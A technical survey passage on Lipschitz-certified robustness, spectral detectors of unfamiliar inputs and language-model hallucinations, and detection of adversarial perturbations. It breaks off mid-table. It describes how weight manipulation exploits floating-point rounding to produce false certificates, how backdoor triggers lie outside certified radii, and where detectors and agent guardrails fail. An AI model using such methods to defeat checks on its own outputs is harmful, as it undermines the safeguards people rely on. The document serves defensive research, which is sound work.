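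In a random features model, the number of neurons can grow while the number of input coordinates stays fixed. Hassani and Javanmard analysed adversarial training for such models in 2022 and again reported a "curse of overparametrization". Their result is compatible with the universal law of robustness because the law gives the size a network needs to fit noisy training labels smoothly, while they calculated the error on attacked test inputs. A model can have low error on attacked inputs without fitting the noise, in which case the law does not require it to be large.

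## Can limiting singular values make a network provably robust?

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a network that withstands every attack its developers tried can still fail against a better one. Limiting the singular values of the weight matrices lets developers calculate, for each input, a distance within which no change can alter the network's answer.

A layer computes Wx + b. For two inputs x and x′, the results differ by W(x − x′), because b cancels. W stretches a vector by at most a factor of its largest singular value, and it stretches some direction by exactly that much, so the largest singular value is the layer's Lipschitz constant. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so applying it between layers can't increase the distance. If the layers have largest singular values s₁, s₂, …, s_K, two inputs a distance t apart are at most s₁t apart after the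 first layer, s₂s₁t after the second, and so on. The product s₁s₂⋯s_K is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

### The margin certificate

A classifier computes one score per class and answers with the highest. Let m be the margin, the lead of the top score over the runner-up, and let L be an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A change of length r moves the vector of scores by at most Lr. The most damaging move lowers the top score and raises a rival by the same amount, which is Lr/√2 for each of them. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2·Lr, and the answer can't change as long as r is smaller than

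m / (√2·L).

This radius is the certificate. *Lightweight Lipschitz Margin Training for Certified Defense against Adversarial Examples* (2018) credits the condition to Tsuzuku and colleagues, who also trained networks to satisfy it.

Suppose a network gives an image the scores 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for toaster, so the margin m is 1.5. If the Lipschitz constant L is 1, no change to the image shorter than 1.06 can alter the answer. If L is 50, the guaranteed radius is only 0.021. Doubling every score doubles both m and L and leaves the radius unchanged, so a large margin does not guarantee robustness without a known Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), compares two classifiers on the same image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network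 built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

If the attacker's limit applies to each coordinate separately, the factor √2 becomes 2. (Anyone copying the formula should beware of *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), which prints the condition for this case as m > Lr/2 instead of m > 2Lr. With the two scores x and −x, L is 1. At x = 0.3 the margin is 0.6, which passes the printed condition for r = 1, yet moving x to −0.7 flips the answer.)

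### How loose the product can be

The product bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. These directions almost never align in random matrices.

Ten square Gaussian matrices whose entries have variance 1/width each have a largest singular value near 2, so the product bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Nait Saada and Naderi (2024) prove in *A simple proof of almost sure convergence for the largest singular value* that, for a product of k such matrices, the square of the largest singular value tends to (k + 1)^(k+1)/k^k. For k = 10 this is 11¹¹/10¹⁰ = 28.5, so the largest singular value is about 5.3 and the bound is about 190 times too large. The product stretches vectors by 5.3 only in the worst direction. Its squared singular values average 1, as Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) point out in *Resurrecting the sigmoid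 in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, so the length of a typical vector is about unchanged.

The gap widens quickly with depth. For a hundred layers, the true value is about 16.5 and the bound is about 10³⁰.

The gap between the product bound and the actual Lipschitz constant remains when ReLU is added. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) proved, in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, that a wide random ReLU network with d inputs, h hidden layers and no biases has a Lipschitz constant of √(d·ln(eh)), up to a constant factor. Going from one hidden layer to ten raises this expression by a factor of only 1.8, whereas each extra layer multiplies the product bound by about 2.8. The theorem requires extremely wide layers, with about ten billion neurons each for d = 3,072 and h = 10 if the unspecified constant is 1.

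These calculations show how loose the bound can be, though training may bring the directions of successive layers closer together. Computing the exact constant of a given ReLU network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Developers can either look for a tighter bound or build a network for which the product is accurate.

### Measuring and capping each layer

Power iteration is the standard way to find the largest singular value of a matrix W. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round strengthens the part of v along the top singular direction relative to the rest, so the length of Wv approaches the largest singular value.

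The method takes little computation, but its estimates approach the largest singular value from below. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1.9, and a v that starts halfway between the two directions, ten rounds give 1.989. Because the certificate divides by L, an underestimate makes the guaranteed radius too large. Gram iteration avoids this problem by approaching from above. It uses the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never less than the largest singular value. For the same matrix, this gives a first estimate of 2.76. Squaring WᵀW three times, applying the same formula and taking the sixteenth root gives 2.011. Each step takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

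Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for training image generators, divides each weight matrix by its estimated largest singular value. If the estimates are right, every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the product bound is also 1. But the division also shrinks all the other singular values. Applied to the ten Gaussian matrices, it reduces the largest singular value of their product to 0.005 and the factor by which the product scales a typical vector to about 1/1,000. The certificate would be valid, but the scores would barely respond to the input and the margins would be tiny. Training has to counteract this by raising the other singular values towards 1.

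Convolutional layers caused a more serious error. Such a layer stores a small kernel, but the matrix it applies to a whole image is far larger. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) points out that some early work rearranged the kernel into a small matrix and computed the largest singular value of that matrix instead. For a single channel and a 3 × 3 kernel with every entry equal to 1/3, the rearranged matrix is one row of nine numbers, and its largest singular value is 1. Yet the convolution triples the brightness of a uniform image, because each output pixel is the sum of nine input pixels, each multiplied by 1/3. Ten such layers could amplify a change by a factor of 59,049, while the certificate used L = 1.

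The same paper fixes this by running power iteration with the convolution itself and its transpose, which most software already provides. This accounts for padding and stride, which control how the kernel treats borders and how far it moves at each step. For convolutions that wrap around the edges of the image, *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) computes all the singular values exactly, using the same frequency blocks as Daniely and Mehalel. Capping the singular values exactly is less convenient because, as Brau and colleagues note, changing the blocks separately generally produces a kernel as large as the image.

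### Layers that preserve length

A matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for the linear part of the network.

Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, push each layer's singular values s toward 1 with a penalty proportional to the sum of (s² − 1)². With a suitable step size, one step of gradient descent on the penalty changes s to s + s(1 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. But every update for accuracy disturbs the weights again, and running the correction to the end each time would take too much computation. Developers therefore take only a few steps, which leaves the layers nearly orthogonal but with no strict guarantee.

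Exact methods always keep the weights in the permitted set. One trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) as the layer's weights, which is orthogonal for any θ. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number a, and the exponential is a rotation by the angle a. For ordinary layers, the developer can compute the result once after training and store it, so using the network takes no extra computation. Several types of orthogonal convolution need a Fourier transform in every layer for every input. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) instead provides orthogonal convolutions that work directly on the image.

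*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) moved the restriction into the optimiser. Each update multiplies the current orthogonal matrix by another that is close to the identity, so the first few terms of the matrix exponential approximate it accurately enough. Small errors still build up, so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

LipNeXt also drops convolutions. A single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a plain shift. (The paper states this for kernels of any size, but it holds only when the kernel is small relative to the image. On an image three pixels wide, the row 2/3, 2/3, −1/3 also preserves lengths.) LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before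 and after.

A network with orthogonal weights can still shrink changes to its input if its activation function doesn't preserve length. ReLU sets about half of the coordinates to zero, so ten orthogonal layers with ReLU shrink a typical small change about 32-fold. Pennington and colleagues proved that random ReLU networks can't keep all the singular values of the Jacobian near 1, even with orthogonal weights. GroupSort, from *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, divides the coordinates into small groups and sorts each group, turning (3, 5) into (5, 3), for example. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged, which also preserves length.

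### Tighter bounds for an existing network

When a network can't be rebuilt, a tighter bound can be found by using the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. The product bound relies only on the slope lying between −1 and 1.

For example, the function f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat, then rises with slope 1, then is flat again. Its two weight matrices each have a largest singular value of √2, so the product bound is 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant. The output subtracts the second neuron from the first, so its slope could reach 2 only if the second neuron had a negative slope, which a ReLU never has.

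LipSDP, introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), writes the slope limits as quadratic inequalities and searches for the smallest bound they imply. In this example, that bound is exactly 1. The search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a certain matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025), LipSDP gives the tightest upper bound that any known method guarantees in polynomial time for fully connected networks. But the matrix has a row for every neuron, so a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons needs a matrix with more than 10,000 rows.

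Faster variants give up some accuracy. *ECLipsE* (2024) processes the network one layer at a time, and its fastest version needs only a largest singular value at each step. Syed and Hu derived more formulas of this kind that together improve on that version. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes EP-LipSDP, which turns the semidefinite program into an eigenvalue problem without loosening the bound.

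The factor √2 can also make the certificate smaller than necessary. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) bounds the difference between each pair of scores directly, and its improved calculation gave constants nearly ten times smaller than the simple product. None of these methods makes a network more robust, and if the true Lipschitz constant is large relative to the margins, even the exact value would give small certificates.

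### Certified accuracy in practice

To get large certificates, developers train for large margins, for instance by subtracting √2·L·r from the correct class's score, where r is the desired radius. They then report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least r. The table compares results from Hu and colleagues with those of BRONet, a 2025 network of orthogonal convolutions. All figures are percentages, and the radii are ordinary (ℓ2) lengths with pixel values between 0 and 1.

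| Data set | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million, extra generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million, extra generated images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 | – |
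| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million, extra generated images | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for radius 1 | 41.0 | – | – | 22.4 |

These radii are small. Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a level each. A radius of 1 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph also comes to about two thirds of a level per value when spread evenly.

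Randomised smoothing is the main rival for ℓ2 certificates. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and answers with the most common class. If the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under noise of standard deviation σ, the guaranteed radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz certificate as well. Averaging over the noise makes Φ⁻¹(p) change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever network does the classifying.

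Smoothing therefore works with any classifier, including large pretrained ones, which gives it a big advantage on ImageNet. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained image generator to remove the noise before classification and reached a certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.5. LipNeXt certifies far fewer images, even at a radius less than a third as large.

However, a program can only estimate p_A and p_B by sampling. Hu and colleagues say this takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image and leaves a chance of a false certificate, which researchers typically keep below 0.1%. A Lipschitz certificate takes one run and does not depend on chance.

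Brau and colleagues cite a best accuracy under attack of 74% on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. That figure measures accuracy against known attacks, so the true robust accuracy could be lower. They don't give the norm or radius of the attacks, which matters because tests of adversarial training often allow every colour value to change by up to 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, twelve times 36/255.

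### The loss of clean accuracy

Ordinary classifiers exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet, so a certified network with 57% is more than 23 percentage points behind. Training for a larger radius lowers accuracy further, and the LipNeXt model trained for radius 1 reaches only 41%.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't rule out any way of dividing images into two classes. Any two-class classifier can use the distance to its decision boundary as its score, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score gives the same answers and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its size is exactly how far an attacker has to move an image to reach the boundary. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) adds that the constant can be large, as long as the network separates the classes well. The difficulty is therefore finding a good function with wide margins, and the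 universal law of robustness suggests that small networks can't represent one if they also fit noisy labels.

Larger networks can help. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues increased LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 4,096, which raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On the much smaller CIFAR-10, quadrupling the parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, a drop they attribute to overfitting. Training on generated images reduces this problem. According to experiments that Brau and colleagues cite, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the set again.

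Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to certify. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so their sensitivity grows without limit as the input gets larger. Researchers have designed replacements for these layers with a known Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

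### Attackers who know the method

Unlike a detector, a certificate does not become easier to evade within its radius when it is published. The proof covers every change shorter than the radius, even if the attacker has the weights, the training data and unlimited computing power.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier program that could round the Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights down to 0, which would let it certify any radius. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested certificates computed without rounding on networks that do round. For three normally trained networks at their usual radii, his search found no test image with a false certificate.

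Murray then tested what an attacker who controls the weights could do. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors hide small differences. The network kept 98.33% accuracy and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. Murray's own certifier adds an allowance for rounding and rejects all of these. It takes milliseconds per image and lowers certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors in advance recovers most of the loss.

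A certificate guarantees nothing about changes larger than its radius. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by one level out of 255 is a change of length 0.22, which already exceeds a radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Turning a 3 × 3 patch from black to yellow is a change of length 4.2, so a certificate for the clean image gives no protection against a backdoor with that trigger. If the network contains the backdoor, a certificate computed for the triggered image guarantees that the network will give the attacker's chosen answer for every image within the radius.

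## Can activation spectra flag unfamiliar inputs and false answers?

A certificate doesn't help detect an unfamiliar input. A chest X-ray classifier given a picture of a knee may return a diagnosis and a valid guarantee that no small change to the picture would alter that diagnosis. A detector has to compare the input with the training data to notice the problem. Most detectors compare activations, because two photographs of the same thing can differ in every pixel and still produce similar activations.

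Researchers apply the same idea to hallucinations, the fluent but false answers that language models sometimes give. They usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen anomaly above a randomly chosen normal case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the plain distance from the average is a poor measure of how unusual an activation is. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let μ be the mean activation on the training data, and let v₁, …, v_p be the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_p. The squared distance of an activation h is

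D² = (v₁·(h − μ))²/λ₁ + … + (v_p·(h − μ))²/λ_p

so each term is the squared deviation along one eigenvector, divided by the variance there.

Suppose an input deviates by 2 along a direction with variance 4 and by 0.5 along a direction with variance 0.01. Dividing each squared deviation by its variance gives 4/4 = 1 and 0.25/0.01 = 25. The smaller deviation contributes 96% of the score because the training data almost never deviate that much along its direction.

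The detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes a mean for every class and one covariance matrix per layer. It finds the nearest class mean, changes the input slightly to bring it closer, and measures the distance again. A logistic regression, trained on labelled anomalies, then combines the distances from all layers. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), choosing the nearest class by this distance classified images about as well as the network's own scores, or better. This suggests that the class means are informative, but it is weak evidence about the directions with the smallest variance, which the detector relies on most.

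Those directions are also the hardest to estimate. Even if the true variances are all equal, noise spreads the sample eigenvalues over the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. As the aspect ratio c rises towards 1, the largest eigenvalue grows to at most four times the true variance, while the smallest approaches zero. The distance formula divides by these eigenvalues, so in the earlier example with p = 1,000 and n = 4,000, two equally unusual deviations can contribute amounts that differ by a factor of nine. If p is larger than n, some eigenvalues are exactly zero and the formula divides by zero.

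The errors also inflate the scores of new inputs. For Gaussian activations, D² averages p on the training inputs but about p/(1 − c) on new inputs of the same kind. In this example, the averages are 1,000 and about 1,333, a gap of several standard deviations, so a threshold chosen on the training inputs would flag nearly every new one. Choosing the threshold on separate data corrects for this shift but not for the unequal weighting of directions.

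### Outside the main subspace, or without the main component

*ViM* (2022) avoids dividing by small eigenvalues. It uses the leading eigenvectors of the training activations to define a subspace, then measures the length of the residual, which is the part of a new activation outside that subspace. All directions outside the subspace have equal weight, so errors in individual small eigenvalues do little harm. The developer has to decide how many directions to keep. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also lists the residual's length as a standalone detector.

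ViM then turns the residual into the score of an imaginary extra class. It multiplies the residual by a constant α, which is the average top class score on the training data divided by the average residual, and converts all the scores into probabilities with softmax. Suppose those averages are 12 and 3, so α = 4. An image with class scores 10, 4 and 2 and a residual of 3.5 gets an extra score of 14, and the imaginary class has a probability of 0.98. With a residual of 1.5, the extra score is 6 and the probability is 0.02. The detector responds both to activations in unusual directions and to low scores for all the real classes.

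RankFeat, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no covariance matrix. It arranges one image's activation at a convolutional layer as a matrix, with a row for each channel and a column for each position, and subtracts the component for the largest singular value. The network processes what is left, and RankFeat measures how high the class scores remain. The premise is that unfamiliar images tend to have an unusually large leading singular value. The subtraction removes 95% of the sum of the squared singular values for an image whose values are 10, 2 and 1, but only half for one whose values are 5, 4 and 3, so the first image's class scores should fall further.

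The Mahalanobis detector and RankFeat both do poorly when *RankOOD* (2025) compares detectors on networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The table gives each detector's false alarm rate, in per cent, when it is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images. The similar images come from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the dissimilar ones include digits, textures and scenes.

| Detector | Similar images | Dissimilar images |
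|---|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 54.8 | 58.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.5 | 72.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 95.9 | 66.7 |
| RankFeat | 80.6 | 69.5 |

Flagging images at random would give a false alarm rate of 95%. The simplest method, which flags an image when the network's highest class probability is low, beats both spectral methods in each column. The averages combine very different results. The spectral version with several layers has a false alarm rate of 2.8% for handwritten digits but 96.6% for photographs of places.

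### The spread of several answers

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and disagreement among them is a sign that it is guessing. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced EigenScore, which measures this disagreement with eigenvalues. The model generates K = 10 answers, and the detector records the activation in a middle layer at each answer's last token (a word or part of a word). It then forms a K × K matrix of covariances between the answers, adds 0.001 to the diagonal so that no eigenvalue is zero, and averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues.

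If each activation has length 1 after centring, ten identical answers give one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of zero, for a score of −5.99. Five copies each of two unrelated answers score −5.20, and ten unrelated answers score about 0. A model that repeats the same false answer ten times therefore gets the most reassuring score possible. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by capping extreme activations while the model generates its answers, which raised AUROC by about one percentage point.

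With the LLaMA-7B model, EigenScore's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.83 on four question-answering datasets. Perplexity, which needs only one answer and measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.84. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE.

A detector's measured performance depends heavily on how answers are labelled correct or incorrect. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested EigenScore with labels from ROUGE and from another language model, whose labels agreed much better with human annotators. On Mistral, EigenScore's average AUROC was 0.82 with the ROUGE labels and 0.66 with the language model's labels. On Llama, it fell from 0.76 to 0.69. Simple rules based on answer length did about as well as some elaborate detectors.

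*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets. On question answering, EigenScore averaged between 0.59 and 0.64 across four models, and perplexity between 0.67 and 0.76. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the activations of answers labelled true or false, reached 0.74 to 0.81. The comparison is a little unfair to EigenScore, because *OpenHalDet* used five answers and averaged the activations over all their tokens, which Chen and colleagues had found works less well than using the last token. EigenScore did better on some other tasks, such as code written by Llama-3.2-3B, where it reached 0.77 against 0.54 for perplexity.

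### EigenTrack

Unlike these detectors, *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Marchenko–Pastur law as a reference for what a language model's activations would look like if they were noise. The hypothesis is that activations have a few strong directions while a model answers correctly and become more like noise when it goes wrong.

EigenTrack follows the activations as the model writes:

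1. For each new token, it joins the activations from several layers into one long vector.
2. It stacks the vectors for the most recent N tokens into a matrix and computes the singular values. Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, gives N as 30.
3. It squares the singular values and divides by N to get covariance eigenvalues, then summarises them in 22 features.
4. A small recurrent network, which carries information forward from one window to the next, reads the features in order and outputs the probability that something is wrong.

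The features include the largest eigenvalues, the ratios between neighbouring ones, and the entropy, which is higher when the variance is spread more evenly across the eigenvalues. Two more features measure the distance between the observed spectrum and the Marchenko–Pastur density.

Ettori and colleagues tested seven models from the LLaMa, Qwen, Mistral and LLaVa families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters each. With the best type of recurrent network, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 for detecting false answers and from 0.86 to 0.96 for detecting unfamiliar questions. The table compares EigenTrack with the best competing method on each LLaMa model.

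| Task | Model | EigenTrack | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | LLaMa-1B | 0.842 | 0.820 (HaloScope) |
| False answers | LLaMa-3B | 0.861 | 0.831 (EigenScore) |
| False answers | LLaMa-7B | 0.894 | 0.871 (LapEigvals) |
| Unfamiliar questions | LLaMa-1B | 0.855 | 0.832 (energy score) |
| Unfamiliar questions | LLaMa-3B | 0.892 | 0.877 (cosine distance) |
| Unfamiliar questions | LLaMa-7B | 0.924 | 0.921 (ODIN) |

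The tests are easier than the task names suggest. To produce false answers, Ettori and colleagues gave the model a passage with an unrelated question, and a second language model checked the result. The classifier could therefore succeed by recognising that the question doesn't fit the passage. They interpret the steep rise in AUROC over the first few tokens as an early warning of a false answer, but the mismatch between question and passage is already present at the first token.

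The test for unfamiliar inputs contrasted ordinary web questions with questions about European Union law. EigenTrack trained on labelled examples of both, while its rivals on this task saw no legal questions in advance. Even with this advantage, EigenTrack scored only 0.003 higher on LLaMa-7B than ODIN, a method based on the network's confidence. A real user wouldn't have labelled examples of the next unfamiliar input.

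It is also unclear whether the random matrix features contribute anything. Ettori and colleagues trained classifiers on every set of three features. On LLaMa-7B, the best set scored 0.789 and the worst 0.698, compared with 0.894 for all 22 features. The distance from the Marchenko–Pastur density often appeared in the best sets, so it is informative when only two other features are available. But they didn't test the full set without the Marchenko–Pastur features, which would show whether the simpler features are enough.

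There is a reason to suspect that they are. A window of 30 tokens and a single layer of 4,096 coordinates have an aspect ratio of about 137. Noise of variance σ² would then produce 30 non-zero eigenvalues, all between about 114σ² and 161σ². In other words, the reference spectrum is nearly flat, so a spectrum's distance from it mostly measures how unequal the eigenvalues are, and entropy already measures that. Using more layers makes the reference even flatter. The law also assumes independent samples, and consecutive tokens of one sentence are far from independent. (Anyone reusing the paper's formulas should note that it gives the detection threshold as θ > σ²(1 + √c). The correct condition is θ > σ²√c.)

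### Spectra of attention

Other detectors use attention matrices. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and these weights add up to 1. The weights for all tokens form a square matrix with zeros above the diagonal.

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) treats the attention matrix as a network of links between tokens. Its detector, LapEigvals, subtracts the attention matrix from a diagonal matrix that holds the average attention each token receives from itself and later tokens. The difference is a Laplacian, a matrix used to find bottlenecks in networks. LapEigvals passes the largest eigenvalues from every head and layer to a logistic regression trained on labelled answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 across six datasets.

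The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so no eigenvalue calculation is necessary. If a token puts a weight of 0.1 on itself and the only two later tokens each put 0.7 on it, its eigenvalue is (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 − 0.1 = 0.4. The eigenvalues therefore just show which tokens receive a lot of attention. Two of the same researchers acknowledged this in a later paper, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Its detector, SinkProbe, uses the average attention a token receives without subtracting the token's attention to itself. The spectral interpretation led to a useful feature, but the feature works at least as well without it. SinkProbe came first in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by about one percentage point or less.

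*Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (Khazem, 2026) first makes the attention matrix symmetric, so that its eigenvalues are no longer simple averages, and then examines the gaps between them. The ratio of the smaller of two neighbouring gaps to the larger averages about 0.54 for a large symmetric random matrix and 0.39 for numbers scattered independently. Khazem found that the ratio was closer to 0.54 for correct answers and closer to 0.39 for false ones.

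This does not necessarily contradict EigenTrack, where false answers look more random, because the gaps in a spectrum and its overall shape are separate properties. A highly structured matrix can have gaps distributed like those of a random one, as happens with the energy levels of heavy nuclei.

Khazem also built a score that measures how far the eigenvalues deviate from those of a simulated random matrix, without training on labelled answers. Its average AUROC was 0.71 across six models and six benchmarks. However, correct answers deviated less than false ones on structured mathematics problems and more elsewhere, so a user needs a few labelled answers to know whether a large or small deviation suggests a false answer. A classifier trained on a larger set of spectral features beat LapEigvals by 6.5 percentage points on average.

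Longer answers have larger attention matrices and may be wrong more or less often, so a detector can score well by measuring length. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, found that controlling for length lowered AUROC by up to 0.28. Their measures kept an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.84, but the attention pattern associated with false answers reversed between datasets. Attention was too concentrated in false answers to HaluEval's general questions and too diffuse in false answers to MedHallu's medical questions.

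Dahlem and colleagues also proved that singular values, and the eigenvalues of a symmetrised matrix, can't show the direction in which information flows, because reversing every link leaves them unchanged. They apply this result to LapEigvals too, but the published LapEigvals formula averages the attention a token receives rather than the attention it gives, so reversing the links does change its values.

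*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) applies the symmetrised version of these detectors to AI agents, to catch errors when they call outside tools such as databases. A trained detector is awkward to move to another model because models have different numbers of layers and heads. To test LapEigvals across models, *CHORD* (2026) had to select layers at matching relative depths and a fixed number of answer tokens.

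### What AUROC hides

Suppose that 100 of a million inputs are anomalies, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It raises 95 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 527 is true. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500.

The detector in this example is better than any of those above. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate has an AUROC of 0.99. On the same assumption, EigenTrack, with an AUROC of 0.894 on LLaMa-7B, would flag 45% of normal inputs if it were set to catch 95% of anomalies. At a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, it would catch two or three anomalies in a hundred.

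AUROC doesn't show which of two detectors is better for rare anomalies, because it averages over all possible thresholds. For example, given 100 anomalies and a million normal inputs, one detector might score 80 of the anomalies above every normal input and the other 20 at random. Another might scatter all 100 evenly among the top fifth of the normal inputs. Both would have an AUROC of 0.9, but the first could catch 80 anomalies with no false alarms, while the second would raise about 160,000 false alarms to catch the same number.

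The problem is less severe for language models because false answers are much more common than one in 10,000. If 100,000 out of a million answers are false, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the true answers raises 95,000 true alarms and 45,000 false ones.

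## Can activation spectra detect or remove adversarial perturbations?

An adversarial example is harder to detect than an unfamiliar input because it is a familiar input with a small change. Ordinary variation hides this change along directions in which clean data vary a lot, so most spectral detectors check directions in which clean data barely vary.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Their covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.95 for the direction in which both brighten together, and one of 0.05 for the direction in which one brightens and the other darkens. An attack that changes each pixel by +0.1 or −0.1 at random adds 0.01 to the variance in both directions, an increase of 0.5% in the first and 20% in the second.

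The same holds for any number of pixels. If clean images have variance λ along an eigenvector, and a perturbation moves them along it by an amount Δ unrelated to the image, the variance becomes λ plus the average of Δ². The smaller λ is, the larger the relative increase. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. They looked the same along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues but clearly different along those with the smallest.

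### The last principal components

The principal components of a data set are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, usually numbered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) builds a detector from the last components. The detector whitens an image by dividing its coefficient along each component by the standard deviation of the training images along that component, so that clean images vary equally in every direction. It then computes the variance of the whitened coefficients along the last components. This is nearly the same as keeping only the low-variance terms of the Mahalanobis distance.

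The tests used two attacks, both aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction helps the attacker. The iterative attack takes many smaller steps.

| Data set | Coefficients used | AUROC, one step | AUROC, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
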